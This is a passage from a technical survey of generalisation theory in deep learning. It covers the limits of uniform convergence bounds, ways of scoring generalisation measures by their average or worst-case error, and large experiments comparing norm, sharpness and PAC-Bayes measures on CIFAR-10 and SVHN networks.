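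Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a simple linear task to show that the problem is not limited to particular bounds. Each input has a few coordinates that determine its label and a much larger number, D, that are pure noise. After one pass of gradient descent from zero weights, the classifier's output on an example is the sum of a signal part and a noise part, and the classifier is right if this sum has the same sign as the correct label.

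With their settings, the signal part is 4 in the correct direction for every input. On a training example, the noise part adds about 32 more, because the weights have absorbed that example's noise. On a new example, the noise part is random, with a standard deviation of 32√(m/D). If D is a thousand times m, the standard deviation is about 1, and the classifier is wrong on about one new example in 30,000.

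If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the labels, the noise part becomes about −32, the total is −28, and the classifier mislabels every example. The reversed dataset was as likely to occur as the original, because the noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small share of unlucky datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every function. It cannot exclude the reversal of every dataset, so there is always a classifier with almost no risk but 100% error on a dataset that the bound must cover. The bound on the difference is therefore close to 1.

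The bound is nearly vacuous even if the set contains only classifiers that training produces, all of which have very low risk. A smaller set would not give a guarantee for the algorithm. Nagarajan and Kolter showed that PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous on this task.

They then found the same effect in a trained network with 100,000 hidden units. The network had to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii 1 and 1.1. Test error fell steadily as the training set grew. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of them. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny distortions around the training examples. These distortions hardly affect the error on new data, but they make the bound too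 loose to be useful.

### Replies to Nagarajan and Kolter

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* helps clarify the disagreement by noting that uniform convergence is necessary for a class to be learnable on every distribution, but may still fail to explain why one algorithm succeeds on one distribution.

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) works around the failure by replacing the trained function with a simpler surrogate that has fewer of the distortions. The paper applies uniform convergence to the surrogate and uses other arguments to bound the remaining differences. For linear regression with more coordinates than examples, the surrogate is the smallest weight vector that fits the same inputs with noiseless labels. Nobody can remove the noise from the labels in real data, so the surrogate is useful in proofs but does not give a bound that an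 engineer could calculate.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, change what uniform convergence has to cover. The reversed dataset causes trouble because the classifier does not fit it. If a bound covers only functions with zero training error on the dataset at hand, that case drops out. They studied linear regression with Gaussian inputs and noisy labels, and proved that every weight vector w with zero training error and a length of at most B satisfies

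expected squared error ≤ (1 + γ) × B² × (average squared length of an input) / n

with high probability, where γ shrinks as n grows. Under suitable conditions on how the data vary, a sharper version of this limit for the shortest such vector approaches the variance of the label noise, which no predictor can beat. The bound is then as tight as it could be. It also covers other short vectors, which is evidence that small weights matter here and not some peculiarity of the shortest solution. The proof depends on Gaussian inputs, although Koehler and colleagues see no reason why the result should not hold more widely. *Optimistic Rates* (2021) extends the approach to predictors that do not fit the training data perfectly.

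A third reply starts from a gap in the original proof. On the reversed dataset, the classifier's error is far above its risk, while a useful bound only has to prevent the risk from being far above the training error. Nagarajan and Kolter say that their result does not cover such one-sided bounds. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (Glasgow, Wei and colleagues, 2022) showed that one-sided bounds also fail if they have to hold for a whole class of similar distributions. That requirement is reasonable, since the person who proves the bound does not know the true distribution.

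Glasgow and colleagues nevertheless proved good generalisation in this situation, both for a linear classifier and for a network with one hidden layer. Any classifier with a nearly maximal margin has almost no test error, while one with half that margin may fail completely. A classical margin bound cannot capture this difference, because halving the margin only multiplies the bound by a constant. Their proof works because a classifier must contain enough of the true signal to reach a nearly maximal margin, whatever else it has memorised.

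Together, the replies show that the limit Nagarajan and Kolter found applies to a method of proof. Tight bounds exist for some of the same kinds of task, but each relies on strong assumptions about the distribution.

### How far the theorems reach

The theorems of Gastpar and colleagues apply to any method, so switching methods does not avoid them. But they rule out only a theory that is tight for every distribution. A bound can still be valid for every distribution and tight for some, as the non-vacuous bounds for real networks show.

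Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound should state either the distributions on which it is tight or an assumption about what the algorithm cannot learn. Dziugaite and Roy's bound for handwritten digits, for example, relies on an unstated assumption that gradient descent finds a solution near its starting point where small changes to the weights do little harm. Nobody has shown for which data this is true. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, similarly suggests using unlabelled data to bring information about the distribution into bounds.

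How much a theory must assume depends on the family of tasks. The theorem about parity functions applies only if no algorithm can learn every task in the family from the available data. If some algorithm can, its predictions can stand in for the true labels when estimating any other network's risk. The network's rate of disagreement with those predictions differs from its risk by at most the algorithm's own error. Gastpar and colleagues (2025) themselves note that an accurate learner for a family implies a tight bound for every algorithm on that family. Present-day networks label ordinary photographs very accurately, so the theorems do not rule out a tight theory for a family of such tasks. But it is hard to say which tasks belong to the family without training a network on each one.

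The theorems also give less support than one might expect to the idea of accepting lower precision. In the three-bit example, suppose a theory only has to predict which of the two functions that fit the data is better, without estimating the risk. One has a risk of 0 and the other of 1/2, but the data are the same whichever function is right, so the theory can do no better than a coin toss. Predicting a ranking instead of a number does not help here, because the theory still lacks the necessary information about the task.

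This is good evidence for Dziugaite and colleagues' claim that a satisfactory theory must use some property of the data or the algorithm, but not for their claim that such a theory must also give up precision. Universality might allow a theory to stay precise within a stated family.

### The simplicity of real data

In the example with the folder of photographs, every labelling is equally likely, and almost every labelling is noise. Micah Goldblum, Marc Finzi, Keefer Rowan and Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2023 that real datasets, by contrast, tend to have short descriptions, that neural networks tend to learn functions with short descriptions, and that this match allows one type of model to succeed in many fields. As evidence, they showed that networks designed for images could also compress data from apparently unrelated domains, and that language models with random weights already give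 higher probability to simple sequences.

Real labels are far more compressible than random ones. Lotfi and colleagues compressed the CIFAR-10 labels by about 95,000 bits, and a given scheme can compress at most one labelling in 2 to the power 95,000 by that much. A theorem that covers half of all labellings can therefore be true without applying to any labelling that people care about.

If Goldblum and colleagues are right, a theory may need only the weak assumption that the labels have a description that is short compared with the number of examples. It would need no assumptions about pixels, words or network layers. The description-length bound already works this way.

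Description length must be compared with the number of examples, because a parity function is also simple, taking only d bits to describe on strings of d bits. With d examples or fewer, the description-length formula gives a limit of at least 59 percentage points, which is worse than guessing and agrees with the theorem. With 20 times as many examples as bits, the limit is about 13 points.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, ask what real data are simple relative to, and why, without disputing that they are simple. For example, a function from the whole numbers 0 to 18 to the same set might map 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. Both f(x) = x and the remainder of x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 after division by 19 fit these values, but at x = 0 the first rule predicts 0 and the second predicts 9. Among all the functions that fit, each of the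 19 possible values at 0 occurs equally often. Restricting the choice to a small class does not settle the prediction at 0, because each rule belongs to a class of just 361 functions.

Most people would choose the first, simpler rule and point out that such choices have worked before. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that the same counting argument applies to sequences of tasks. If every sequence is possible, success on past tasks implies nothing about the next one, so the preference for simplicity has to come from something other than the data.

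They propose to replace simplicity with accessibility. A prediction method is accessible if a short program can produce it on a computer that already holds everything available to the learner, such as its software and a copy of the web. Their ideal learner averages the predictions of all programs and gives the short ones more weight, a scheme called Solomonoff induction. They prove that another method can outperform this learner by more than a fixed constant only to the extent that the method's code already contains information about the data. No computer can run the learner exactly. The proof guarantees that no realistic method will do much better, but not that the learner's predictions will be accurate. This guarantee covers all possible data and gives no estimate of the risk.

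The appeal to simple data therefore does not fully explain why induction works at all. This is a lesser fault in a theory of deep learning, since anyone who tests a drug or a bridge also relies on the future resembling the past. The more serious problem is that bounds based on simplicity alone are still far from tight for photographs. A better measure of simplicity might make them tight without any further facts about the data, but nobody has found one yet.

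## How the trade-off is measured: average or worst case

The theorems don't settle how well a theory can do on data used in practice, so researchers test this by experiment. They train many networks, compute a generalisation measure for each one, and check whether the measure predicts the generalisation gap. A measure's score depends on how they combine thousands of these checks, and ranking two measures by their average result can give the opposite order from ranking them by their worst.

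### Ranking networks one hyperparameter at a time

The averaging procedure comes from Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They varied seven hyperparameters, including depth, width and learning rate, over three values each, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They stopped training each network at the same low training loss. Otherwise, differences in training loss alone would have predicted much about the networks' generalisation gaps.

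Since most bounds are vacuous, they compared rankings instead of values. A good measure μ should be larger for whichever of two networks has the larger gap g. Kendall's rank correlation, τ, records how often this is so:

τ = average over all pairs of networks of sign(μ₁ − μ₂) × sign(g₁ − g₂)

A pair in the right order contributes +1 and a pair in the wrong order −1. Perfect agreement gives τ = 1, guessing gives about 0, and a completely reversed ranking gives −1.

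A measure can get a good τ by capturing only one hyperparameter. Suppose it tracks the depth of a network perfectly but ranks networks of the same depth at random. Two-thirds of all pairs differ in depth, and depth has a large effect on the gap, so this measure would reach τ = 0.362 in the experiments even though it contains no information about the other six hyperparameters.

They therefore sorted the networks into small groups in which only one hyperparameter varies. For depth there are 729 groups of three networks each. The average τ over these groups is ψ for depth, and the final score is the average over all seven hyperparameters:

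Ψ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψ₇) / 7

The depth-only measure does well on one of the seven and gets about zero on the rest, so its Ψ cannot be much above 1/7, or 0.14. It scored 0.11.

To show what counts as a high score, Jiang and colleagues also ranked the networks by their true gaps plus random noise. With noise of about two percentage points, τ was 0.714 but Ψ was 0.487. Networks that differ in one hyperparameter often have similar gaps, so a small error can reverse their order.

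### A test for common causes

A measure can have a high Ψ even if lowering it would not shrink the gap. For example, a higher learning rate might lower the measure and separately lower the gap. Jiang and colleagues tried to distinguish such cases from causal ones with a second test, based on Verma and Pearl's 1991 algorithm for finding causal relations.

The test fixes some of the hyperparameters and asks whether the measure still carries information about the gap. With two learning rates and two depths, for example, there are four groups of networks that share both settings. For each pair within a group, one records which network has the larger measure (V_μ) and which has the larger gap (V_g). The mutual information I between these two records is zero if the first is no help in guessing the second. Dividing it by the entropy H, which is the uncertainty about the gap's order, gives a number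 from 0 to 1. The final score is the lowest such number over all sets S of at most two hyperparameters:

K(μ) = min over S of I(V_μ; V_g | S) / H(V_g | S)

If both orders are equally common, a measure that predicts the order correctly for 90% of pairs scores 0.53, and one that is correct for 70% scores 0.12. The depth-only measure scores zero because it does no better than chance once depth is fixed.

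Mutual information ignores direction, so a measure that is wrong about 90% of pairs also gets 0.53. Dziugaite and colleagues also object that the test averages over the values of the fixed hyperparameters, which can hide a failure at one value, and that fixing only two hyperparameters leaves the other five free to act as common causes. Fixing all seven doesn't help, because every measure then scores zero. A reviewer of their paper thought that score was appropriate, because networks trained with identical settings perform about equally well and there is nothing for a measure to explain.

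The test also assumes that hyperparameters affect the gap only through some measure. The organisers of a 2020 contest to predict generalisation, including Dziugaite and Roy, nevertheless used it to decide the ranking. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), who describe the contest in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, considered the test more principled than Ψ, although the two scores usually agreed closely.

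### Taking the largest error

For Dziugaite and colleagues, an environment in this kind of test is a pair of settings that differ in one hyperparameter, such as depth 2 and depth 3 with everything else equal. They trained ten networks with each setting, using different random seeds, which gives 100 pairs per environment. If C and G are the measure and the gap for the first network of a pair, and C′ and G′ those for the second, the sign-error in environment e is

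SE(e, C) = ½ × average over pairs of [1 − sign(G′ − G) × sign(C′ − C)]

A pair in the right order adds 0 and a pair in the wrong order adds 1, so the sign-error is the share of pairs that the measure gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. The robust sign-error over a family F of environments is the largest of these values:

robust sign-error = max over e in F of SE(e, C)

The average sign-error over the family serves the same purpose as Ψ, and the formula (1 − Ψ)/2 converts Ψ to an error rate. A Ψ of 0.487 corresponds to an error rate of about 26%. The two averages differ slightly because Ψ weights every hyperparameter equally, while a plain average gives more weight to hyperparameters with more environments.

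### The origin in invariant prediction

The idea of judging a predictor by its worst environment draws on research on causal inference. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) start from the property that, in a causal model, the distribution of a quantity given all its direct causes stays the same under any intervention on other parts of the system. In one gene-knockout dataset, the activity of one gene varied more when experimenters had disabled other genes. But at any given level of a second gene's activity, the first gene's activity had much the same distribution with and without the knockouts, which makes the second gene a plausible cause.

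The economist Trygve Haavelmo recognised in the 1940s that causes give stable predictions. Peters and colleagues reasoned in the other direction, from stable predictions to causes. They collect every set of variables that predicts equally well in all environments and keep only the variables common to all these sets. With a chosen level of confidence, every variable that remains is a direct cause. The method needs environments that differ, since almost any set of variables looks stable across similar ones.

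Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, connects causal prediction to worst-case error. Suppose Y equals X₁ plus noise and X₂ equals Y plus noise, so X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ an effect. In a single environment, the best prediction b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ uses both variables. If somebody then adds a large number to X₂, Y stays the same but the prediction moves by b₂ times that number, so the worst-case error has no limit unless b₂ is zero. A shift in X₁ moves Y by the same amount, so b₁ has to be 1. The predictor with the smallest worst-case error is therefore the causal one, provided nobody interferes with Y directly or changes how it depends on X₁.

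Dziugaite and colleagues use the criterion but do not draw the causal conclusion. Their family covers changes to hyperparameters, the dataset and the amount of training data, which are far from all possible interventions.

### Two measures and ten environments

Suppose that measure A is wrong on 5% of pairs in nine environments and on every pair in the tenth. Measure B is wrong on 30% of pairs in each of the ten.

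| | Average sign-error | Robust sign-error |
|---|---|---|
| Measure A | 0.145 | 1.0 |
| Measure B | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Theory A makes half as many mistakes as theory B on average, so it is better by that measure. But A fails completely in at least one setting, while B does better than guessing in every setting, so B is better in the worst case.

An engineer who is equally likely to face any of the ten changes should use A. But if the tenth environment is the step from four layers to five, and the engineer has to decide whether to add a fifth layer, A will be wrong every time, and its average does not show this. A's failure is also more informative for a researcher. An error rate of 100% means that something in the tenth environment reverses the relation between A and the gap, so the researcher knows where to look for the cause. B's errors are spread evenly, so they do not single out any environment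 to investigate.

Both scores depend on which environments the researcher chooses. If the researcher leaves out the tenth, A wins on both. If the researcher uses a finer grid that replaces the tenth with five similar environments, A's average rises to 0.39 and B wins on both. A single odd environment can determine the maximum, while the average depends on how many environments of each kind the researcher includes.

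One reviewer complained that Dziugaite and colleagues had "only poetically justified" the maximum, by comparing a theory to a chain with a weakest link, and they do not give a theorem in its favour. A better justification seems to be that one clear failure refutes a theory meant to hold in every environment of a family, though this makes the maximum too strict for a theory meant to hold only in most of them. The choice does not always matter in practice. *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) reports that τ, Ψ and the sign-errors all favoured the same group of measures.

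### Percentiles and subfamilies

One compromise is to ignore a fixed share of failures. Dziugaite and colleagues report the 90th percentile of the sign-error as well as the maximum. If the 90th percentile is low, the measure would have been robust in about 90% of the environments. Ignoring one environment in ten reduces A's worst error to 0.05, so A beats B again. If A failed in two environments, B would do better on the percentile, although A's average of 0.24 would still be lower.

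*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) makes the same compromise when training models for use in new settings. It seeks a predictor that does well with probability α over a distribution of environments, where α = 1 is the worst case. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) adds that optimising for the worst case tends to produce overly cautious predictors, which guard against outcomes that are unlikely in practice. This reasoning depends on how likely each environment is. A grid of hyperparameters doesn't provide those probabilities, so "90% of environments" means 90% of whatever the researchers put on the grid. Using a percentile also means that the environments excused are the ones with the worst failures.

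Subfamilies avoid this second problem because a researcher can name them in advance. One might report the robust sign-error separately for changes in depth, width and training-set size. A single score can hide Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across a whole set reverses within its parts. Martin and Mahoney (2021) found an example in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, which examined competition networks that read house numbers. Across all the networks, the better ones had smaller spectral norms (a measure of the size of the weights), as theory predicts, but in nearly every group of networks with the same depth, the better ones had, if anything, larger norms.

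Martin and Mahoney include robust scores among the aggregates that can hide such a reversal. They are right about the final score alone, but each of Dziugaite and colleagues' environments changes a single hyperparameter, so breaking the results down by hyperparameter would reveal the reversal.

The robust sign-error also depends on how finely the environments are divided. Dziugaite and colleagues repeated their analysis after pooling, for instance, all changes from depth 2 to depth 3, whatever the width or learning rate. The largest errors of some measures then fell well below 100%, because pooling had averaged out their failures. A robust sign-error therefore means little unless one knows how much averaging took place inside each environment.

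### Differences too small to count

A test on 10,000 images cannot reliably order two networks whose risks are almost equal, and a measure should not lose marks for failing to predict noise. Jiang and colleagues counted every pair. Dziugaite and colleagues filter them. If the measured gaps of two networks differ by d, their order is right as long as neither measurement is off by more than d/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, with m test images, the chance of this is at least

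χ = (1 − 2 exp(−2m(d/2)²))²

They drop every pair for which χ is 0.5 or less. With 10,000 images, those are the pairs that differ by less than 1.96 percentage points. The rest get a weight of χ − 0.5, so a pair that differs by two points has a weight of 0.03 and a pair that differs by three has 0.46. They discard an environment if its weighted pairs are equivalent to fewer than 12 equally weighted ones. Of 4,000 environments in which only the width changed, 328 remained.

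When they turned the filter off, the average sign-errors of many measures rose, but the maxima hardly changed.

The filter is stricter than its threshold of 0.5 suggests, because Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. If two networks have risks near 15%, the standard error of the difference between their test errors is about half a point, so the cutoff of 1.96 points is roughly four standard errors. The filter therefore discards many pairs whose order is hardly in doubt. In effect it fixes the precision of the test, because it excludes differences smaller than about two points.

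With a cut-off of 12, chance can still affect the maximum. A measure no better than random guessing will get 12 independent pairs all wrong about once in 4,096 tries, so over thousands of environments near the cut-off it could easily show one complete failure by chance. A measure that is wrong about 30% of pairs would get all 12 wrong about once in two million tries. Pairs that share a network are not independent, which makes complete failures by chance somewhat more likely.

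### What a ranking leaves out

Doubling a measure, or taking its logarithm, leaves every ranking the same. This allows researchers to test vacuous bounds, but it also means that a bound of a million per cent can have a sign-error of zero. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore ran a separate test of whether measures predict the gap's numerical value. There are now 1,000 environments, each consisting of one hyperparameter setting with ten random seeds. They predict the gap as aC + b, with a at least zero and the same a and b in every environment, and choose a and b to minimise the largest mean squared error in any environment. They compare the result with the best constant prediction, for which a is zero. Because the fit uses the true gaps, the test shows how precise a measure could be after ideal rescaling, not whether a bound is numerically tight as it stands.

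The noise filter also hides some wrong predictions. Suppose a measure predicts that doubling a network's width will greatly increase the gap, but the gap stays the same. The filter removes that environment, so the error doesn't count against the measure.

Rankings also ignore the cost of a mistake. Choosing a network whose gap is two points too large and choosing one whose gap is twenty points too large both count as a single error, apart from the filter's weights. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, add a test of this. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, evaluated them on blurred, noisy or otherwise altered images, and let each measure choose one network from a set. The score is

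regret = (gap of the chosen network − smallest gap) / (largest gap − smallest gap)

The best measure, based on how sharply the training loss rises when the weights change, had an average regret of 0.13. Choosing by accuracy on unaltered validation images gave 0.18, with overlapping margins of error, and choosing at random gave 0.39. Nakai and colleagues also computed Ψ and the sign-errors, and found that several measures with promising averages were unreliable when only the learning rate changed. They warn that the network with the smallest gap need not be the most accurate, since a network that does equally badly on training images and new ones has no gap. The two earlier studies largely avoided this problem by training every network until it fitted nearly all its training data.

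None of these scores accounts for how much information a measure uses. The error on 10,000 fresh labelled images is a generalisation measure in the broad sense, and it would correctly order almost every pair that passes the filter. Jiang and colleagues exclude it by barring measures from using held-out data. Dziugaite and colleagues separately compare the variables that measures use, so the robust sign-error covers only part of the trade-off.

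## What the large experiments found

By 2019 researchers had proposed dozens of generalisation measures, but most had tested theirs on only a few networks. Two large studies then tested many measures in the same experiments. One scored them by their average success, the other by their worst failure. A public contest tested new measures on networks that the measures' designers had not seen.

### Forty measures on the same networks

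Jiang and colleagues computed about 40 measures for their 2,187 CIFAR-10 networks. Including five repetitions and a further set trained on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks.

The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input. The product of these norms over all layers limits how strongly a network can react to a small change in an image, and several well-known bounds grow with this product. The path norm is the sum, over every route from an input to an output, of the product of the squared weights along that route. Sharpness depends on how far the weights can move in the most harmful direction before the network mislabels 10% of its training images, and a shorter distance means a sharper network. One variant measures each weight's movement relative to that weight's size.

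| Measure | τ over all pairs | Ψ | ψ for depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.91 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.53 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| True gap plus noise of two points | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

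Among pairs of networks that differed in only one hyperparameter, the spectral-norm bound ordered about 72% wrongly, which is worse than chance. Depth caused many of these errors. Deeper networks nearly always had smaller gaps in this experiment, but the number of parameters and the product of spectral norms both rose with depth. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, caused similar errors because it usually reduced the gap but increased the norms.

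The path norm did much better. Its scores in the main results are positive for all seven hyperparameters, although in the paper's full table its Ψ is slightly lower, at 0.28, and its score for dropout is negative.

Sharpness relative to weight size did best, putting about 24% of pairs in the wrong order. It beat the true gap with two points of noise added when scored by Ψ, but not by τ. It did worse when only dropout changed, getting 43% of pairs wrong, against 17% for the noisy true gap. The scores were similar on SVHN, where Ψ was 0.52 for this measure, 0.29 for the path norm and −0.33 for the spectral bound.

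Some measures taken from the training run were also informative. The variance of the gradients at the end of training had a positive score for every hyperparameter and a Ψ of 0.29. Networks that took more steps to reach a training loss of 0.1 tended to have smaller generalisation gaps.

Jiang and colleagues concluded that sharpness and the related PAC-Bayes measures were the most promising, and that many norm-based measures fail to capture generalisation. Their test for common causes adds little support for this. They report that sharpness relative to weight size had the highest score, 0.054, but their full table gives 0.056 for a version of the spectral bound that usually ranks models in the wrong order. This can happen because the test ignores whether a measure rises or falls with the generalisation gap. Both scores are also low compared with 0.164 for the true gap with two percentage points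 of noise added.

### Every measure failed somewhere

Dziugaite and colleagues varied the learning rate, depth, width, number of training images (from 6,250 to 50,000) and dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN), which gave 1,000 settings. They trained ten networks with each setting, 10,000 in all, and dropped about 300 that did not fit their training data well enough. Counting each pair of settings in both directions gives 16,000 environments with 100 pairs of networks in each, or 1.6 million comparisons.

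All 24 measures had a robust sign-error of 1, meaning that each ordered every pair wrongly in at least one environment. This result alone is limited evidence against the measures, since a weak measure could fail completely in one of so many environments by chance. The results for each hyperparameter are more informative.

Most measures correctly predicted that more training data would shrink the generalisation gap, partly because of how they were constructed. Dziugaite and colleagues divided the complexity term in each measure, c, by the number of training images, m, and took the square root, which gives √(c/m). Such a measure gets the direction wrong only if c more than doubles when m doubles. The parameter count does not change with the data, so a measure based on it cannot fail this test. Some measures did fail, including products of the layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the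 sum of a layer's squared weights). These measures sometimes grew with the training set, mostly in shallow, narrow networks. Nagarajan and Kolter had found the same fault in a dedicated experiment. Dziugaite and colleagues' worst-case score detected it automatically, while the average sign-errors were usually low.

Every measure failed completely to predict the effect of depth in at least one environment, and many failed in most environments. A few PAC-Bayes measures did best. One of these depends on how much random noise a network tolerates in its weights, relative to their size. It predicted well how the generalisation gap changed from three blocks of layers to four, but was wrong every time from four to five. From five to six, the gap changed too little to judge the measure. Almost all its failures were on CIFAR-10.

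**Width.** The noise filter left only 328 of the 4,000 environments, because width hardly affected the gap. All the networks were heavily overparameterised, and the widest had only twice as many filters per layer as the narrowest. The 328 environments amount to 164 distinct comparisons, since the order of two settings does not affect the sign-error. Every measure had a robust sign-error close to 1 on these comparisons. The measures are therefore unreliable in the unusual cases where width matters, but this result provides little evidence about the other 92% of environments. Even when Jiang and colleagues varied width by a factor of four, wider networks had smaller gaps in only about 59% of pairs.

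For changes in learning rate, norm-based measures did better than the others. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of norm matters a great deal. In their study, the product of Frobenius norms scored 0.54, and the distance of the weights from their starting values scored −0.72.

The measures predicted generalisation better when the analysis was restricted to SVHN. Every measure still failed completely in at least one environment, but many did well in about 90% of them, and the path norm predicted the effect of every change in depth correctly. The remaining failures were also easier to trace to particular conditions. One PAC-Bayes measure predicted incorrectly in ten of the depth environments, all with wide networks, low learning rates and only 6,250 training images.

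### Why the studies disagree about depth

Jiang and colleagues found that when only depth changed, the path norm ordered about 97% of pairs of networks correctly on CIFAR-10, and the better sharpness measures ordered about 91% correctly. Dziugaite and colleagues found that no measure did much better than chance on the same kind of comparison.

The disagreement can't come from mixing two datasets, because it remains on CIFAR-10 alone. The noise filter is also an unlikely cause, since it lowered the average error for many measures.

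The networks differed more. Two-thirds of the settings in the first study used dropout, and none in the second did. The first study compared networks of two, four and eight blocks. With such large steps, the deeper network almost always had the smaller gap, so any measure that falls as depth rises gets a high score. The second study compared every depth from two to six, and its smaller networks overfitted CIFAR-10 badly. The published results do not show which of these differences matters most.

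In both studies, the path norm predicts the effect of depth on SVHN almost perfectly. How well a measure predicts the effect of depth therefore seems to depend on the family of networks and the data as well as on the measure. This supports Dziugaite and colleagues' view that a theory needs a stated scope. It also means that neither study establishes how well the path norm works in general.

### Wrong order, useful size

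Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether a rescaled measure could predict the size of the gap. Many measures, especially the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures based on noise in the weights, had a smaller worst-case error than the best constant prediction, even though each had ordered every pair wrongly in some environment.

The two tests penalise different mistakes. Suppose the gaps in a family run from 5 to 45 percentage points. The best constant prediction, 25, is off by up to 20 points. Now suppose a measure predicts every gap to within three points, but always gives 14 for a setting whose gap is 12, and 12 for one whose gap is 14. Its sign-error for that pair is 1, yet it predicts sizes far better than the constant does. In the actual study, the gap depended strongly on the number of training images, which every measure included, so a measure could predict the large differences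 between settings while getting small ones wrong.

The average errors in this test were similar for all measures, while the worst-case errors varied more. Dziugaite and colleagues take this as further evidence that averages hide failures. But for an engineer who needs only a rough estimate, the result is more encouraging than the robust sign-errors.

### A contest with hidden networks

Both studies computed existing measures on networks of a single basic design. The contest at the 2020 NeurIPS conference tested whether new measures would carry over to other networks. Each participant submitted a program that takes a trained network and its training data and returns a number, which should be larger for networks with larger gaps. The organisers, Jiang and colleagues, provided networks for two tasks in full. For two more, participants saw only their programs' scores. The ranking depended on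 four hidden tasks, which used photographs of flowers and pets, pictures of clothing, and a version of CIFAR-10 with randomly flipped and cropped training images. There were 550 networks in all, and each fitted at least 99% of its training data (Mouton, 2024, *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*).

The organisers scored each entry with the test for common causes, averaged over tasks. They also supplied a weak baseline, the VC dimension, and a strong one, the true generalisation gap with added noise, which they expected few entries to beat.

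Parth Natekar and Manik Sharma won the competition with a method that measures how tightly a network groups images of the same class in its internal representations. The method combines this with the network's accuracy on artificial images, each the average of two training images from one class. The runners-up, Kashyap and colleagues, tested how well a network still labelled its training images after flips, crops, colour changes and edge filters. Neither method uses the size of the weights.

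The winners' score fell by 41% from the development tasks to the hidden ones, and the runners-up's fell by 76%. Mouton takes this to suggest that current measures are not robust enough to work across architectures and datasets. Another entry, *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (2020), also reports that the best predictor varied from task to task.

Part of the fall may also have occurred because the networks in the hidden tasks were harder to rank. The gap in test accuracy between the best and worst networks averaged 25 percentage points on the development tasks but under 9 on the hidden tasks, and it was only 3.2 for the clothing pictures. The contest did not filter out small differences, so chance had more influence on the true order in the hidden tasks. Even a measure that worked equally well on all the tasks would probably have scored somewhat lower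 on the hidden ones.

Later methods scored higher on the same networks. *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) makes a synthetic test set with a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to imitate its training images. This method beat the top three teams by a large margin on tasks with CIFAR-10 or VGG-style networks (VGG is a standard image architecture). But *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) objects that the method does not connect generalisation to any characteristic of the network, though the same is true of a real test set.

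Mouton's own measure does come with a proposed reason. It is the distance from a training image to the nearest point where the network's label changes, measured only along the main directions in which the training images vary. On the contest's networks, it generally outperformed other measures, including the same distance measured in any direction. But the organisers had released all the tasks by then. Researchers can now check a measure against the formerly hidden networks while designing it, so a high score no longer shows that the measure works in new settings.

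### Corrupted images

Changing the test images is another way to try a measure in an unfamiliar setting. Nakai and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10: a three-layer convolutional network, the Network-in-Network design that both 2020 studies used, and a residual network, in which shortcuts carry signals past some of the layers. They compared how well each measure worked on ordinary test images with how well it worked on two altered sets, one of corrupted images and one of sequences of small perturbations.

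Many sharpness measures remained useful on the altered images. Several other measures predicted poorly on ordinary images but were informative on the altered ones. These included measures based on gradients and measures of calibration, which is how well a network's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A researcher who screened measures on ordinary images alone would have discarded these.

The results also depended on the architecture and on which hyperparameter was varied. On corrupted images, calibration measures had a Ψ of 0.36 for Network-in-Network, but only 0.04 for the three-layer network and 0.09 for the residual one. For Network-in-Network, a broad set of measures was fairly reliable when only weight decay (a penalty on large weights) changed, but not when the learning rate changed.

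The evidence on the type of alteration is weaker. The measures ranked in a similar but not identical order on the two altered sets, and Nakai and colleagues did not test whether a measure chosen on one type of alteration would work on another.

When used to pick one network from a set, the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input did almost as well as the best sharpness measure. Choosing the network with the lowest loss on ordinary validation images was no better than choosing at random. The test used 26 sets of candidates, which share architectures and often networks. Its results also depend on a cut-off in training loss that Nakai and colleagues did not fix in advance, and some comparisons between families of measures change without it. The small differences among the leading measures are therefore unreliable.

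### Beyond small image classifiers

All these experiments used small networks that classify small images. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021) notes that most earlier work on predicting generalisation also used images. Dziugaite and colleagues left out residual networks because it is unclear how many of the bounds apply to networks with shortcut connections. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also have them.

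In *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure called prunability, the smallest fraction of its weights that a network can keep without a marked rise in training loss. When they widened residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, test error fell. The number of weights that had to be kept grew, which wrongly suggests worse generalisation, but the fraction shrank. The same pruning experiment can therefore give a right or a wrong prediction, depending on whether one uses the fraction of weights kept or the number.

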